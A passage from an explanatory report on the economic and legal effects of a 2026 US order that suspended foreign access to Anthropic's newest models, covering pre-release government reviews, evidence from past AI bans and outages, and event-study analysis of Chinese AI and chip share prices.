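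The November chip rule raises a similar but milder legal problem. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity is a service outside the export regulations. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those regulations to remote access, passed the House in January 2026 but has not become law. The problem is milder because the chip rule limits the use of a physical object that was exported under US law, whereas only Fable 5's answers had left the country.

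Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the June order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that the model counts as informational material, which Congress has protected from some emergency economic controls.

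Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. American courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer binds anyone, and Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. So courts have still not ruled on the main question, whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model is an export. Commerce could send another letter on the same grounds at any time, and the developer would have to decide within hours whether to obey it.

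### Review and approval before release

Ten days before the June letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary procedure for reviewing new models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release so officials can look for advanced hacking abilities and other security risks. The order expressly creates no licence or permit requirement.

Anthropic had in effect already done what the order envisaged. It gave officials a preview of Fable 5 and worked with them, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack the safeguards before launch. It still faced a cutoff three days after release. Prior review lowers the chance of an unpleasant discovery, but Amazon's finding came after the review ended.

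On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" when he announced it. The administration approved a general launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. Customers outside the group had to stay with older models for about two weeks, but nobody lost a model they were already using.

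The Center for American Progress doubts that OpenAI's consent was voluntary, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. HSF Kramer makes the same point about the executive order, under which a developer may decline a review but then has to consider the risk of an export-control letter. The restrictions also divided the president's allies. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that limiting access to the best American models would endanger the country's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

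*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, cites two unnamed people who said that government officials began deciding in July which companies could use the newest models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously picked their own partners. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate if officials have no formal veto but developers accept their choices.

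In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as highly sought after and its workings as unclear. Membership could give a bank extra weeks to find and repair its own security flaws with a model that attackers cannot yet use, while competitors outside the programme would have to wait.

The rules for the reviews are also secret. The White House finished its framework on 1 August and showed it to selected companies three days later. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the text. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already submitted edits to a draft, according to Fortune (2026). Five Democratic senators complained of an "unpredictable approach" to oversight, citing the June order and the staged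 release of GPT-5.6.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their concern that the largest developers know the rules while smaller and open-source ones must guess. Officials may have good reason to hide the details of their hacking tests, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those risks do not obviously justify hiding which models need a review, how long it takes or who decides.

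The White House has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until a US review is complete, according to CNA's 24 September report, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to certain US organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the practice is not uniform. But a US official said the policy was for the US to review every new frontier model first, which would make even close allies wait for the strongest ones.

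## What a cutoff costs the firms that use models and the firms that sell them

No published study has measured what Fable 5's customers lost in June 2026. The best evidence on users comes from earlier cases in which a regulator or a technical fault cut off access to a model without warning. Economists treat these cases as natural experiments because users did not choose when to lose access, and researchers can compare them with similar people who kept it.

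### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return four weeks later. Researchers have looked most closely at programmers, because the code-hosting site GitHub keeps a time-stamped record of their public work. They use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in programmers' activity in Italy with the change in nearby countries over the same days. If activity fell by 2% in Italy and rose by 3% in France, the method would attribute a fall of 5 percentage points to the ban.

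*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky released within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, found that the output of Italian professionals fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. They later replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found no such drop. It followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. On an average day, 23% of users produced some output. The ban raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

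Experienced programmers resolved fewer of their projects' bug reports and requests. But among users with newer accounts, the share producing output rose by 1.9 percentage points, and project owners accepted more of the code they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that took a long time to correct, though they cannot rule out that ChatGPT had simply distracted them.

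Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, object that a few days is too short for work that cycles through design, coding, testing and feedback. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT cut coding activity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%, and novices lost the most productivity.

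The 6.4% figure is the better guide to a cutoff of several weeks, although a longer window leaves more time for unrelated differences between the countries to affect the result. The two studies still contradict each other about novices. This may be partly because Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues added up how much people produced.

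Both studies probably understate the effect of losing AI altogether. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy, and searches for software that disguises a user's location jumped after the ban. ChatGPT was also far weaker in 2023 than the models programmers use now.

A fall in coding activity can exaggerate the loss of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. For every 100 commits and 100 releases without the tools, there would be 280 commits and 130 releases with them. If a cutoff undid those gains overnight, commits would fall by 64% and releases by 23%, so counting commits would make the loss look nearly three times as large as counting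 releases would.

The ban affected office work too. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that financial analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

### Outages

Outages are much more common than bans, and much shorter. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, counted 303 disruptions to Anthropic's services for software developers and 175 to OpenAI's between January 2025 and October 2026, excluding any shorter than an hour or longer than a day. They lasted an average of 2.8 hours at Anthropic and 5.1 at OpenAI.

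Wu used these outages to study people who write trading bots for Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records when a trader releases a new program and when an existing program trades, so Wu could measure the two separately. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of normal. It was 82% the next day and 66% the day after that. Three days after the outage, it rose to 123%, probably because traders were catching up on delayed work, though that rebound is within the margin of error. Over the four days, the shortfall totaled about 0.6 of a normal day's releases.

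Bots already running made as many trades as usual. They have to decide within milliseconds and cannot wait several seconds for a model's reply, so their owners use AI to write them but not to run them. A firm whose product calls a model for every customer request has no such protection.

Skills that staff have learned from a model can also reduce the harm from a cutoff. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down. This would not help a firm whose AI agents handle cases without staff, or the invented bank from earlier sections if its newer employees never learned to settle disputes by hand.

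*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume also fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in the shares of companies with recent news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared five-minute intervals and put the fall at 5.6% for small investors. Both findings measure investors' use of ChatGPT rather than the cost of losing it, since an investor who skips a trade may be better or worse off.

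### Customers in June 2026

Press coverage of the June shutdown contains many warnings but few documented losses. In CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Nadia Kadhim of the research non-profit Aithos warned of far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks. Only two new models were offline, so UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* exaggerated when it described European and Asian businesses as locked out of their AI infrastructure for 19 days. Legion LegalTech, which sued the government, is the clearest example of a customer claiming harm, but no court has tested its claim.

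The Pentagon's break with Anthropic better shows how long a large organisation needs to leave a supplier it really uses. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them, including the Defense Department, six months to phase it out (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026). Three and a half months were not enough to move everything, even though the department's leaders were eager to leave. The department did not publish the cost of the move.

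### The loss to the whole economy

For an economy-wide estimate, economists usually start with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978). If a supplier becomes slightly less productive, the percentage fall in total output is approximately

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} \approx \frac{\text{supplier's sales}}{\text{GDP}} \times \frac{\Delta A}{A}$$

where $Y$ is total output and $A$ is the supplier's productivity. In a competitive market, customers buy a service until the last unit is worth just what they pay for it, so their spending shows how much a small loss would hurt. The formula uses all of the supplier's sales, including those to other firms, and so takes account of effects further down the chain.

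Suppose a developer's sales equal 0.2% of GDP and a cutoff forces its customers to use fallback models that do 20% less useful work for the same money. Output is then 0.2% × 20% = 0.04% lower while the cutoff lasts. Over 18 days, the loss is 0.04% × 18/365, or about 0.002% of a year's output. For the United States, with a GDP of roughly $32 trillion, that would be about $630 million.

These inputs are illustrative, but the first is close to Anthropic's current size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share prospectus, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is about $67 billion a year, or 0.21% of American GDP, though some of it comes from customers abroad. Revenue had grown 45% in three months, so the share for the second quarter, when the cutoff happened, was nearer 0.15%. Fable 5 accounted for only a small part of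 that. The 20% is a guess, because no study has measured how much less useful Fable 5's customers found their fallback models.

Hulten's formula is reliable only for small shocks. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) why it can badly understate the effect of losing something hard to replace. Electricity companies' sales are a small share of GDP, but a long blackout stops factories, shops and hospitals. As electricity becomes scarce, customers will pay far more for what remains, so its share of spending, and therefore its weight in Hulten's formula, rises during the shock.

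Baqaee and Farhi illustrate this with the oil shocks of the 1970s, which they treat as a 13% fall in supply. Oil's share of world output rose from 1.8% to 7.6%. The formula gives a loss of 0.23% of world output using the original share (13% × 1.8%), and 0.61% using the average of the two shares, 4.7%.

A simple economy with two inputs, AI and everything else, shows how the same effect could work for a model. If customers keep a fraction $a$ of the model's usefulness during the cutoff, output falls to

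$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda a^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $Y_0$ is output before the cutoff and $\lambda$ is the developer's sales as a share of GDP, again 0.2%. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily customers can replace lost AI with something else, such as staff time. A value near zero means they hardly can. The table gives the share of a year's output lost in an 18-day cutoff.

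| Ease of substitution | Customers keep 80% of the model's usefulness | Customers keep 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's approximation | 0.0020% | 0.009% |
| σ = 1 | 0.0022% | 0.023% |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.0025% | 0.087% |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.0070% | 3.9% |

Hulten's formula is roughly right when a good fallback is available, unless substitution is very hard, but it can be wrong by a factor of several hundred when customers lose nearly everything. The 3.9% figure describes something like a national blackout, with output 80% below normal for 18 days. The evidence from bans and outages does not suggest that language models are that essential today. The June suspension belongs in the left-hand column because Opus 4.8 and competitors' models were still on sale.

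The loss also depends on how long the cutoff lasts, because substitution gets easier with time. Suppose customers lose 20% of the model's usefulness for three days, then finish adapting a substitute and lose only 5% for the remaining 15 days. Hulten's formula now gives a loss of 0.0007% of annual output instead of 0.002%. Some delayed work also gets done afterwards, as the Ethereum traders' releases suggest. But in a long cutoff, delays become permanent losses when firms miss deadlines and customers give up waiting.

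A cutoff that barely changes GDP can still ruin a single firm. If Legion could not run its platform on another model, for example, its clients might move to a competitor.

### Developers' sales and contracts

A developer loses sales of the model it withdraws, but it keeps the customers who switch to its older models. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens at launch, twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). A customer who replaced $10,000 a day of Fable 5 output with the same number of Opus tokens would still have paid Anthropic $5,000 a day.

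Anthropic's profit may have fallen by much less than its sales, because the newest models are expensive to run. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* points out that developers usually subsidise their strongest models at first. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra for it. The suspension therefore spared Anthropic some of the cost of serving these subscribers without an immediate loss of revenue. This saving is not a net gain, because developers sell below cost to win customers who will pay more later.

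Anthropic's revenue figures do not isolate the effect of the suspension. Revenue grew 45% in a quarter, which was slow for the company, but Mowshowitz blames stronger competitors, some unpopular Anthropic models and Fable's data-retention rules rather than the suspension.

Customers may also become less willing to sign long contracts. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote after the order, according to Axios. Firms were already wary of such contracts in case a competitor released a better model, and the order gave them another reason for caution.

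Such caution is a problem for Anthropic because its customers can cut their spending much faster than it can cut its costs. Most of its revenue is billed by usage, and five customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, not far below its current annualized revenue.

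Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%. If revenue had been 10% lower and costs the same, nearly all of that profit would have disappeared. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could easily survive such a quarter, but a developer with smaller reserves might not.

Customers have shown little sign so far of holding back. In the 12 months to the end of September, more than 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic, compared with about 950 a year earlier. But much of that growth came before June, and the total does not show how long customers were willing to commit.

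Anthropic now lists the June order among the risks in its prospectus. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warns that similar actions could follow and, whatever their outcome, harm its reputation with customers, employees and investors. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the disclosure is poor evidence of how large the risk is.

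Fortune suggested at the time that the order could dampen investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic's planned share sale. FutureSearch estimated the damage by comparing its forecasts from before and after the order. Its forecast for annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the chance of a share sale by late that month fell from 88% to 78%. It also widened its range for Anthropic's market value 90 days after the sale, lowering the bottom end from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised the bottom end to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast, so the order does not seem to have delayed the sale much, though investors might have paid more without it.

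### The incentive to train better models

A developer pays for training before a model earns anything, and it has only a few months to recover the money before better models appear. In a hypothetical case, training costs $3 billion and the model then earns $500 million a month, after running costs, for eight months. The developer earns $4 billion, a profit of $1 billion. An 18-day cutoff would reduce that profit by about $300 million, so training the model would still be worthwhile. But if the developer lost its foreign customers for all eight months, and they accounted for 40% of earnings, it would earn only $2.4 billion, less than it spent on training. A lasting restriction would therefore affect the incentive to train far more than a short one.

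While Fable 5 was offline, the Swiss bank UBS wrote in *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade* that lasting restrictions could discourage developers from training more capable models, especially if new abilities triggered the restrictions. About half of the demand for AI computing comes from training, so chipmakers would suffer too. UBS did not expect this to happen, because it doubted that the restrictions would last.

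Economists and industry groups have long made a similar case about other technologies. *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, warned that broad controls would reduce the revenue that American firms invest in staying competitive. It forecast that firms would lose $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in export sales over five years, depending on how strict the controls were.

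Frontier developers depend less on current sales than most exporters do, because investors pay for much of the model training in advance. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held most of it. A restriction would therefore discourage training mainly by lowering what investors expect future models to earn.

A developer can also profit from a restricted model by using it internally. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for its models to help build their successors, and a model that Anthropic cannot sell could still do that. But the June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it interfered with research as well as sales. UBS warned that lasting limits based on nationality could push some of the best researchers towards laboratories in other countries.

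A weaker incentive is not always bad for security. If the government restricts models because their safeguards fail, developers have a reason to spend more on safeguards, as Anthropic did with its new filter. Officials may also be glad if developers put less effort into hacking abilities in particular. The economic objection is stronger if the government restricts whichever model is most capable, because then safety work would not protect the developer's investment.

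### Evidence from controls on goods

Researchers know more about controls on goods, which the United States has used far longer. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. They also found that after Washington imposed controls on exports to Russia in 2014, affected firms became less likely to sell the targeted goods there, as intended. But these firms also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. One possible reason is that a firm spreads the fixed costs of exporting over all its foreign sales, so losing one market makes the others less profitable.

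A study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Silva and colleagues found similar effects among American suppliers affected by controls on exports to China. The suppliers' profits, employment, bank borrowing and share prices fell. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, which examines the chip industry, notes that these suppliers did not find new customers in allied countries either. It suggests that foreign buyers may avoid American firms that could come under further controls.

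That reasoning applies just as well to hosted models. A European bank choosing a supplier has the same reason to worry about the next order restricting access, and developers, like chipmakers, need large sales to cover their upfront costs.

The size of the losses is much harder to apply to AI models. The Russian controls closed one foreign market for years, while the June order closed every market, including the American one, for less than three weeks. A machine maker that loses an export licence may be left with goods built for a customer it spent years winning. A model developer can use its chips for other work and restore the service within a day or so of getting permission. But its customers can leave almost as quickly, because many have no expensive equipment tying them to one supplier.

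Frontier developers are also growing much faster than a typical exporter. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier. A restriction could cost such a company billions of dollars in sales while its revenue and payroll kept rising. A study that looked for falling payrolls, as the Census paper did, could miss that loss.

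## How share prices respond to restrictions

Share prices can show losses that don't appear in revenue or payrolls. A share's price depends on what investors expect the company to earn for years ahead, so an order that slows a fast-growing company should lower its share price within days. But share prices also respond to interest rates, oil prices and analysts' opinions. Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from the rest.

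### How an event study works

The researcher first takes a period before the news, the estimation window, and measures how the share normally moves with the market:

$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on share $i$ on day $t$ (its percentage price change), and $R_{mt}$ is the return on the whole market. The coefficient $\beta_i$ measures how strongly the share responds to the market, $\alpha_i$ is its average return on a day when the market does not move, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part the market does not explain. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the one these estimates predict. Adding up the abnormal returns over the days around the news, the event window, gives the cumulative abnormal return:

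$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\hat{\alpha}_i + \hat{\beta}_i R_{mt}), \qquad CAR_i = \sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2} AR_{it}$$

Suppose a share has an $\alpha$ of zero and a $\beta$ of 1.5. On the day of the news, the market falls 2% and the share falls 7%. The predicted return is −3%, so the abnormal return is −4%. The next day, the market rises 1% and the share rises 2.5%. The predicted return is 1.5%, so the abnormal return is 1%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −3%.

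The result measures the effect of the news only if the news was a surprise. If investors already thought an order was 60% likely, and it would cut the share's value by 10%, the price will have fallen about 6% beforehand and only the remaining 4% will show up in the window. The window must also be free of other important news about the company. Researchers need to average many cases because any single share can jump for no clear reason.

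### The first trading day after the suspension

The June order meets the requirement of surprise. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June, after American exchanges had closed for the weekend, so Monday 15 June was the first day investors could trade on the news. Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet sold shares to the public, so the reaction can be measured only in other companies' share prices.

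Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had the sharpest share price response. Its shares closed at HK$1,097 on the Friday, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026), and rose 32.8% to close at HK$1,457 on the Monday.

The table compares Zhipu with other companies. The Hong Kong closing prices come from Sing Tao Headline's *恒指升124点 二万五得而复失 联想升9% 智谱飙33% 专家指后市仍弱｜港股收市* (2026), and Nvidia's price comes from Sing Tao Headline's *内地零售及固投逊预期 恒指挫348点 ATＭ领跌 联想逆市升4%｜港股收市* (2026). The last column is a crude abnormal return that assumes an $\alpha$ of 0 and a $\beta$ of 1. The benchmark for the Hong Kong shares is the Hang Seng Tech index, which rose 1.3%, and the benchmark for Nvidia is the technology sector of the S&P 500, which rose 3.4%.

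| Company | Main AI business | Change on 15 June | Change minus benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Models | +32.8% | +31.5 points |
| MiniMax | Models | +7.0% | +5.7 points |
| Biren | Chip design | +10.6% | +9.3 points |
| SMIC | Chip manufacturing | +7.0% | +5.7 points |
| Alibaba | Cloud computing and models | −0.8% | −2.1 points |
| Baidu | Cloud computing and models | −0.8% | −2.1 points |
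| Tencent | Cloud computing and models | −0.9% | −2.2 points |
| Nvidia | Chip design | +3.5% | +0.1 points |

Zhipu's $\beta$ is hard to estimate properly. Event studies often use an estimation window of about 100 trading days that ends well before the news, and Zhipu had been listed for only about 100 in all. But the choice of $\beta$ hardly matters here. Even with a $\beta$ of 3, the predicted rise is only 3.9%, which leaves an abnormal return of 28.9%.

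### Why Zhipu's shares jumped

Zhipu opened its new flagship model, GLM-5.2, to all subscribers to its coding service that Saturday evening, according to etnet's *AI大模型概念股｜美禁外國人用Anthropic最新AI模型，智譜即宣布GLM5.2全量開放股價飆升，比MINIMAX更值博？* (2026). It also promised to release the weights within days. Chang reports in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that the subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium coding plans. The launch and the American order both fell between the same two trading days in Hong Kong, so even the shortest possible event window cannot separate their effects on the share price.

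The two events may also have reinforced each other, so that part of the rise came from their combination rather than from either one alone. In its announcement, quoted in NDTV's *This AI Firm’s Stock Jumped 33% After US Government Restricts Access*, Zhipu declared that advanced AI should not "be withdrawn at any time". A model that customers can download and keep is more attractive when the US government has just restricted access to another.

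Analysts added a third piece of news. JPMorgan raised its target price for Zhipu from HK$950 to HK$1,400, and Bloomberg's *Zhipu shares soar 48% after JPMorgan picks Chinese firm as AI winner* attributes the jump mainly to that increase. JPMorgan cited the visibility of Zhipu's models and the company's power to raise prices. Bank of America also began covering Zhipu, with a "buy" rating and a target of HK$1,250. Zhipu's shares closed above both targets that day.

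Some of the rise was probably a rebound. On 12 June Zhipu's shares were 45% below their peak of two weeks earlier, as investors waited for July, when early shareholders would be free to sell. Monday's gain recovered about 40% of that fall. The shares had risen by nearly 5% over the previous Thursday and Friday, before anyone knew of the order.

Zhipu's shares also jump a lot in ordinary times, so the usual significance tests are of little use for them. Suppose the standard deviation of Zhipu's daily abnormal return is 10%, which would be enormous for a large company. Under a normal distribution, a rise of 31.5% or more, just over three standard deviations, should then happen about once in five years. But Zhipu had risen 36.9% on 13 May. GMT Eight's *Hong Kong AI Stocks Surge on Anthropic Fundraising and Benchmark Results* (2026) attributes that jump to a good benchmark result and also reports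 that Anthropic was raising money.

The size of the gain is another reason for doubt. Zhipu, which has roughly 446 million shares, gained about HK$160 billion ($20 billion) in market value in a day, some 200 times its 2025 revenue. A few weeks of extra business from Fable 5's former users could not be worth nearly that much. Either investors expected a lasting shift towards Chinese models, or most of the rise had other causes.

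### MiniMax and the larger Chinese companies

MiniMax is the best available comparison. Like Zhipu, it develops models and trades in Hong Kong, and its shares had also lost about half their value in two weeks. If the order had given both companies the same boost and nothing else had affected MiniMax, the order would account for about 6 points of Zhipu's 31.5-point gain.

But other news also affected MiniMax. JPMorgan cut its target for the stock from HK$1,100 to HK$400, according to EFE's *La china Zhipu AI se dispara hasta un 48 % en bolsa*, and a strong new model from Zhipu, a direct competitor, was bad for MiniMax, while Bank of America's "buy" rating helped it. MiniMax was down 2.2% at midday but closed up 7%, so the size and direction of its reaction depend on the time of measurement. Investors may also have thought that Zhipu would gain more from the order because its models are better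 at coding, which Fable 5 was best known for. The 6 points could therefore be too high or too low.

Shares in Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all fell, even though all three companies develop models and sell cloud computing. This is evidence against the idea that investors expected Chinese AI in general to take over Anthropic's foreign customers, but it is weak because these companies earn most of their money from shopping, advertising and games.

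### Chip shares and the UBS prediction

UBS had predicted that lasting restrictions would hurt chip shares and help software shares. But on 15 June the main American index of chip companies rose sharply, and both Chinese chipmakers in the table beat their benchmark.

The main news on Wall Street that day was a preliminary deal between the United States and Iran to end their war, not the order. American oil prices fell by almost 5%. Carew and Dikshit explain in *Wall Street rallies, Dow ends with record on US-Iran deal* that cheaper oil eased fears of inflation and higher interest rates, to which technology shares are sensitive. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks extend gains as oil tumbles on Iran deal* (2026) reports that technology was the best-performing sector and energy the worst, down 3.6%, which fits this explanation. At least two brokers had also raised their price targets for the memory-chip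 maker Micron.

Chinese chipmakers' shares rose for a different reason, an industry body's higher forecast for global chip sales, according to cnyes' *〈港股盤後〉科網與半導體強勢 恒指漲0.5% 溜溜梅上市首日暴漲逾193%*. Large moves in chip shares were common that month. A week earlier, when no restriction was expected, American chip shares had risen 5.6% in a day after their worst sell-off since 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Rally in AI Trade Revival After Plunge*.

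The best evidence on UBS's prediction about chips is Nvidia's abnormal return, which was close to zero. This suggests that investors did not expect the order to reduce demand for AI chips much. UBS's prediction about software is harder to check because the S&P 500 technology sector includes both software companies and chipmakers.

### Longer windows

A longer window captures the trades of investors who react slowly, but also the effects of more unrelated news. By the end of the first week after the suspension, Zhipu's shares had risen 91% and MiniMax's 25%, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic被禁，智谱却涨疯了* (2026). Huxiu attributes the difference to investors' new belief that having the best model matters more than selling the most tokens.

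Other market news came out that week. On 17 June, China's securities regulator signalled that it would make it easier for AI companies to list in Shanghai. GMT Eight's *MINIMAX-W (00100) has risen by more than 11%* (2026) links this to another jump in MiniMax's share price. American shares fell the same day because the Federal Reserve hinted at higher interest rates. International Business Times' *Nasdaq Surges 1.91% to Close at Record 26,517.93 Before Holiday* reports that they rose again on 18 June after news that Intel would make chips for Apple.

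Prices also fell while Fable 5 was still offline. On 23 June, Zhipu fell 10% and MiniMax 16.5% in a worldwide sell-off of technology shares, according to Sing Tao Headline's *恒指挫432点 国指步技术熊 阿里失守「红底」 MINIMAX泻17% 专家料继续跌｜港股收市* (2026). MiniMax did not keep its gains. Its shares reached HK$311.60 on 6 August after jumping as much as 22.8% during the day, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Shares Surge After Joining Hong Kong Stock Connect* (2026). That price was still 21% below its level before the suspension.

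The lifting of the controls could serve as a second test, though an imperfect one. If the order raised Zhipu's value, lifting the controls should have lowered it. Commerce lifted them in two steps, on 26 and 30 June, and investors could guess the second from the first. Chip shares were also recovering on 29 June from their worst week in more than a year, according to Bloomberg's *US Stocks Get Tech Boost After AI-Fueled Selloff*.

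A higher share price can help a competitor even if investors have misjudged the news. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 24 June Zhipu was considering a multibillion-dollar share sale. To raise HK$10 billion, Zhipu would have had to sell 9.1 million shares at the 12 June price but only 4.6 million at the 23 June price, so existing shareholders would have given up about half as much of the company.

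### Evidence from controls on chips and other goods

Economists know much more about controls on goods, because they can average over hundreds of cases. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the New York Fed study from the previous section, tracked American suppliers' share prices around the days when the Commerce Department added their Chinese customers to its restricted lists. Its share-price sample covers 250 events from 2010 to 2022, affecting 156 suppliers, mostly makers of electronics and industrial machinery.

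The estimation window ran from 150 to 50 trading days before each announcement, and the event window from 10 days before to 20 days after. The three-factor model predicts returns from the market return, the difference in returns between small and large companies, and the difference between cheap and expensive shares. A five-factor version adds profitability and investment. The sample excludes American companies whose trade secrets were stolen by the listed firms, since the theft itself could have lowered those companies' share prices.

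The suppliers' shares fell an average of 2.5% more than predicted, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total. Most of the fall came in the first few days after the announcement. The shares showed no clear movement in the ten days before it, which suggests little of the news had leaked.

These figures also show why one event is not enough to detect the effect. Two days after the announcement, the average cumulative abnormal return was −2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.8% to −1.5%. If the 250 events were independent, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for single events, more than three times the size of the effect, so the effect was visible only in the average. The true uncertainty may be somewhat greater, because several suppliers can share a customer and react to the same announcement.

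The suppliers' later financial results suggest that investors were right to worry. Compared with similar firms, their revenue fell by 8.6% and their operating profit by about a quarter. They formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers and ended more existing ones, even with Chinese firms that were not on the lists. Revenue fell much more than share prices did, perhaps because investors expected the loss to fade or because they underestimated it. The samples also differ, because the revenue comparison leaves out the 16 of 145 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. Including those cases gives similar results.

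The losses reach ordinary savers through investment funds. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025) found an abnormal fall of 3.6% in affected suppliers' shares, using a somewhat different sample. A fund with an extra 2.5% of its money in these shares earned 0.22 percentage points less that month than other funds of the same style. After adjustment for the five factors, the gap was 0.09 points, which matches the direct loss from those shares (2.5% × 3.6%). The rest of the unadjusted gap may reflect poor returns on the funds' other holdings.

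Active fund managers sold some of their affected shares within the month. Over three months, they also sold shares in other American exporters to China that were not yet subject to any controls. If investors treated AI models the same way, an order against Anthropic would also make them warier of OpenAI and Google.

The suppliers' competitors gained. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a preliminary study, compared American and Chinese suppliers of the same listed firms from five days before each announcement to five days after. Abnormal returns were negative for the American suppliers and positive for the Chinese ones, which later expanded and earned higher profits. Crosignani, Han and colleagues found that suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with it.

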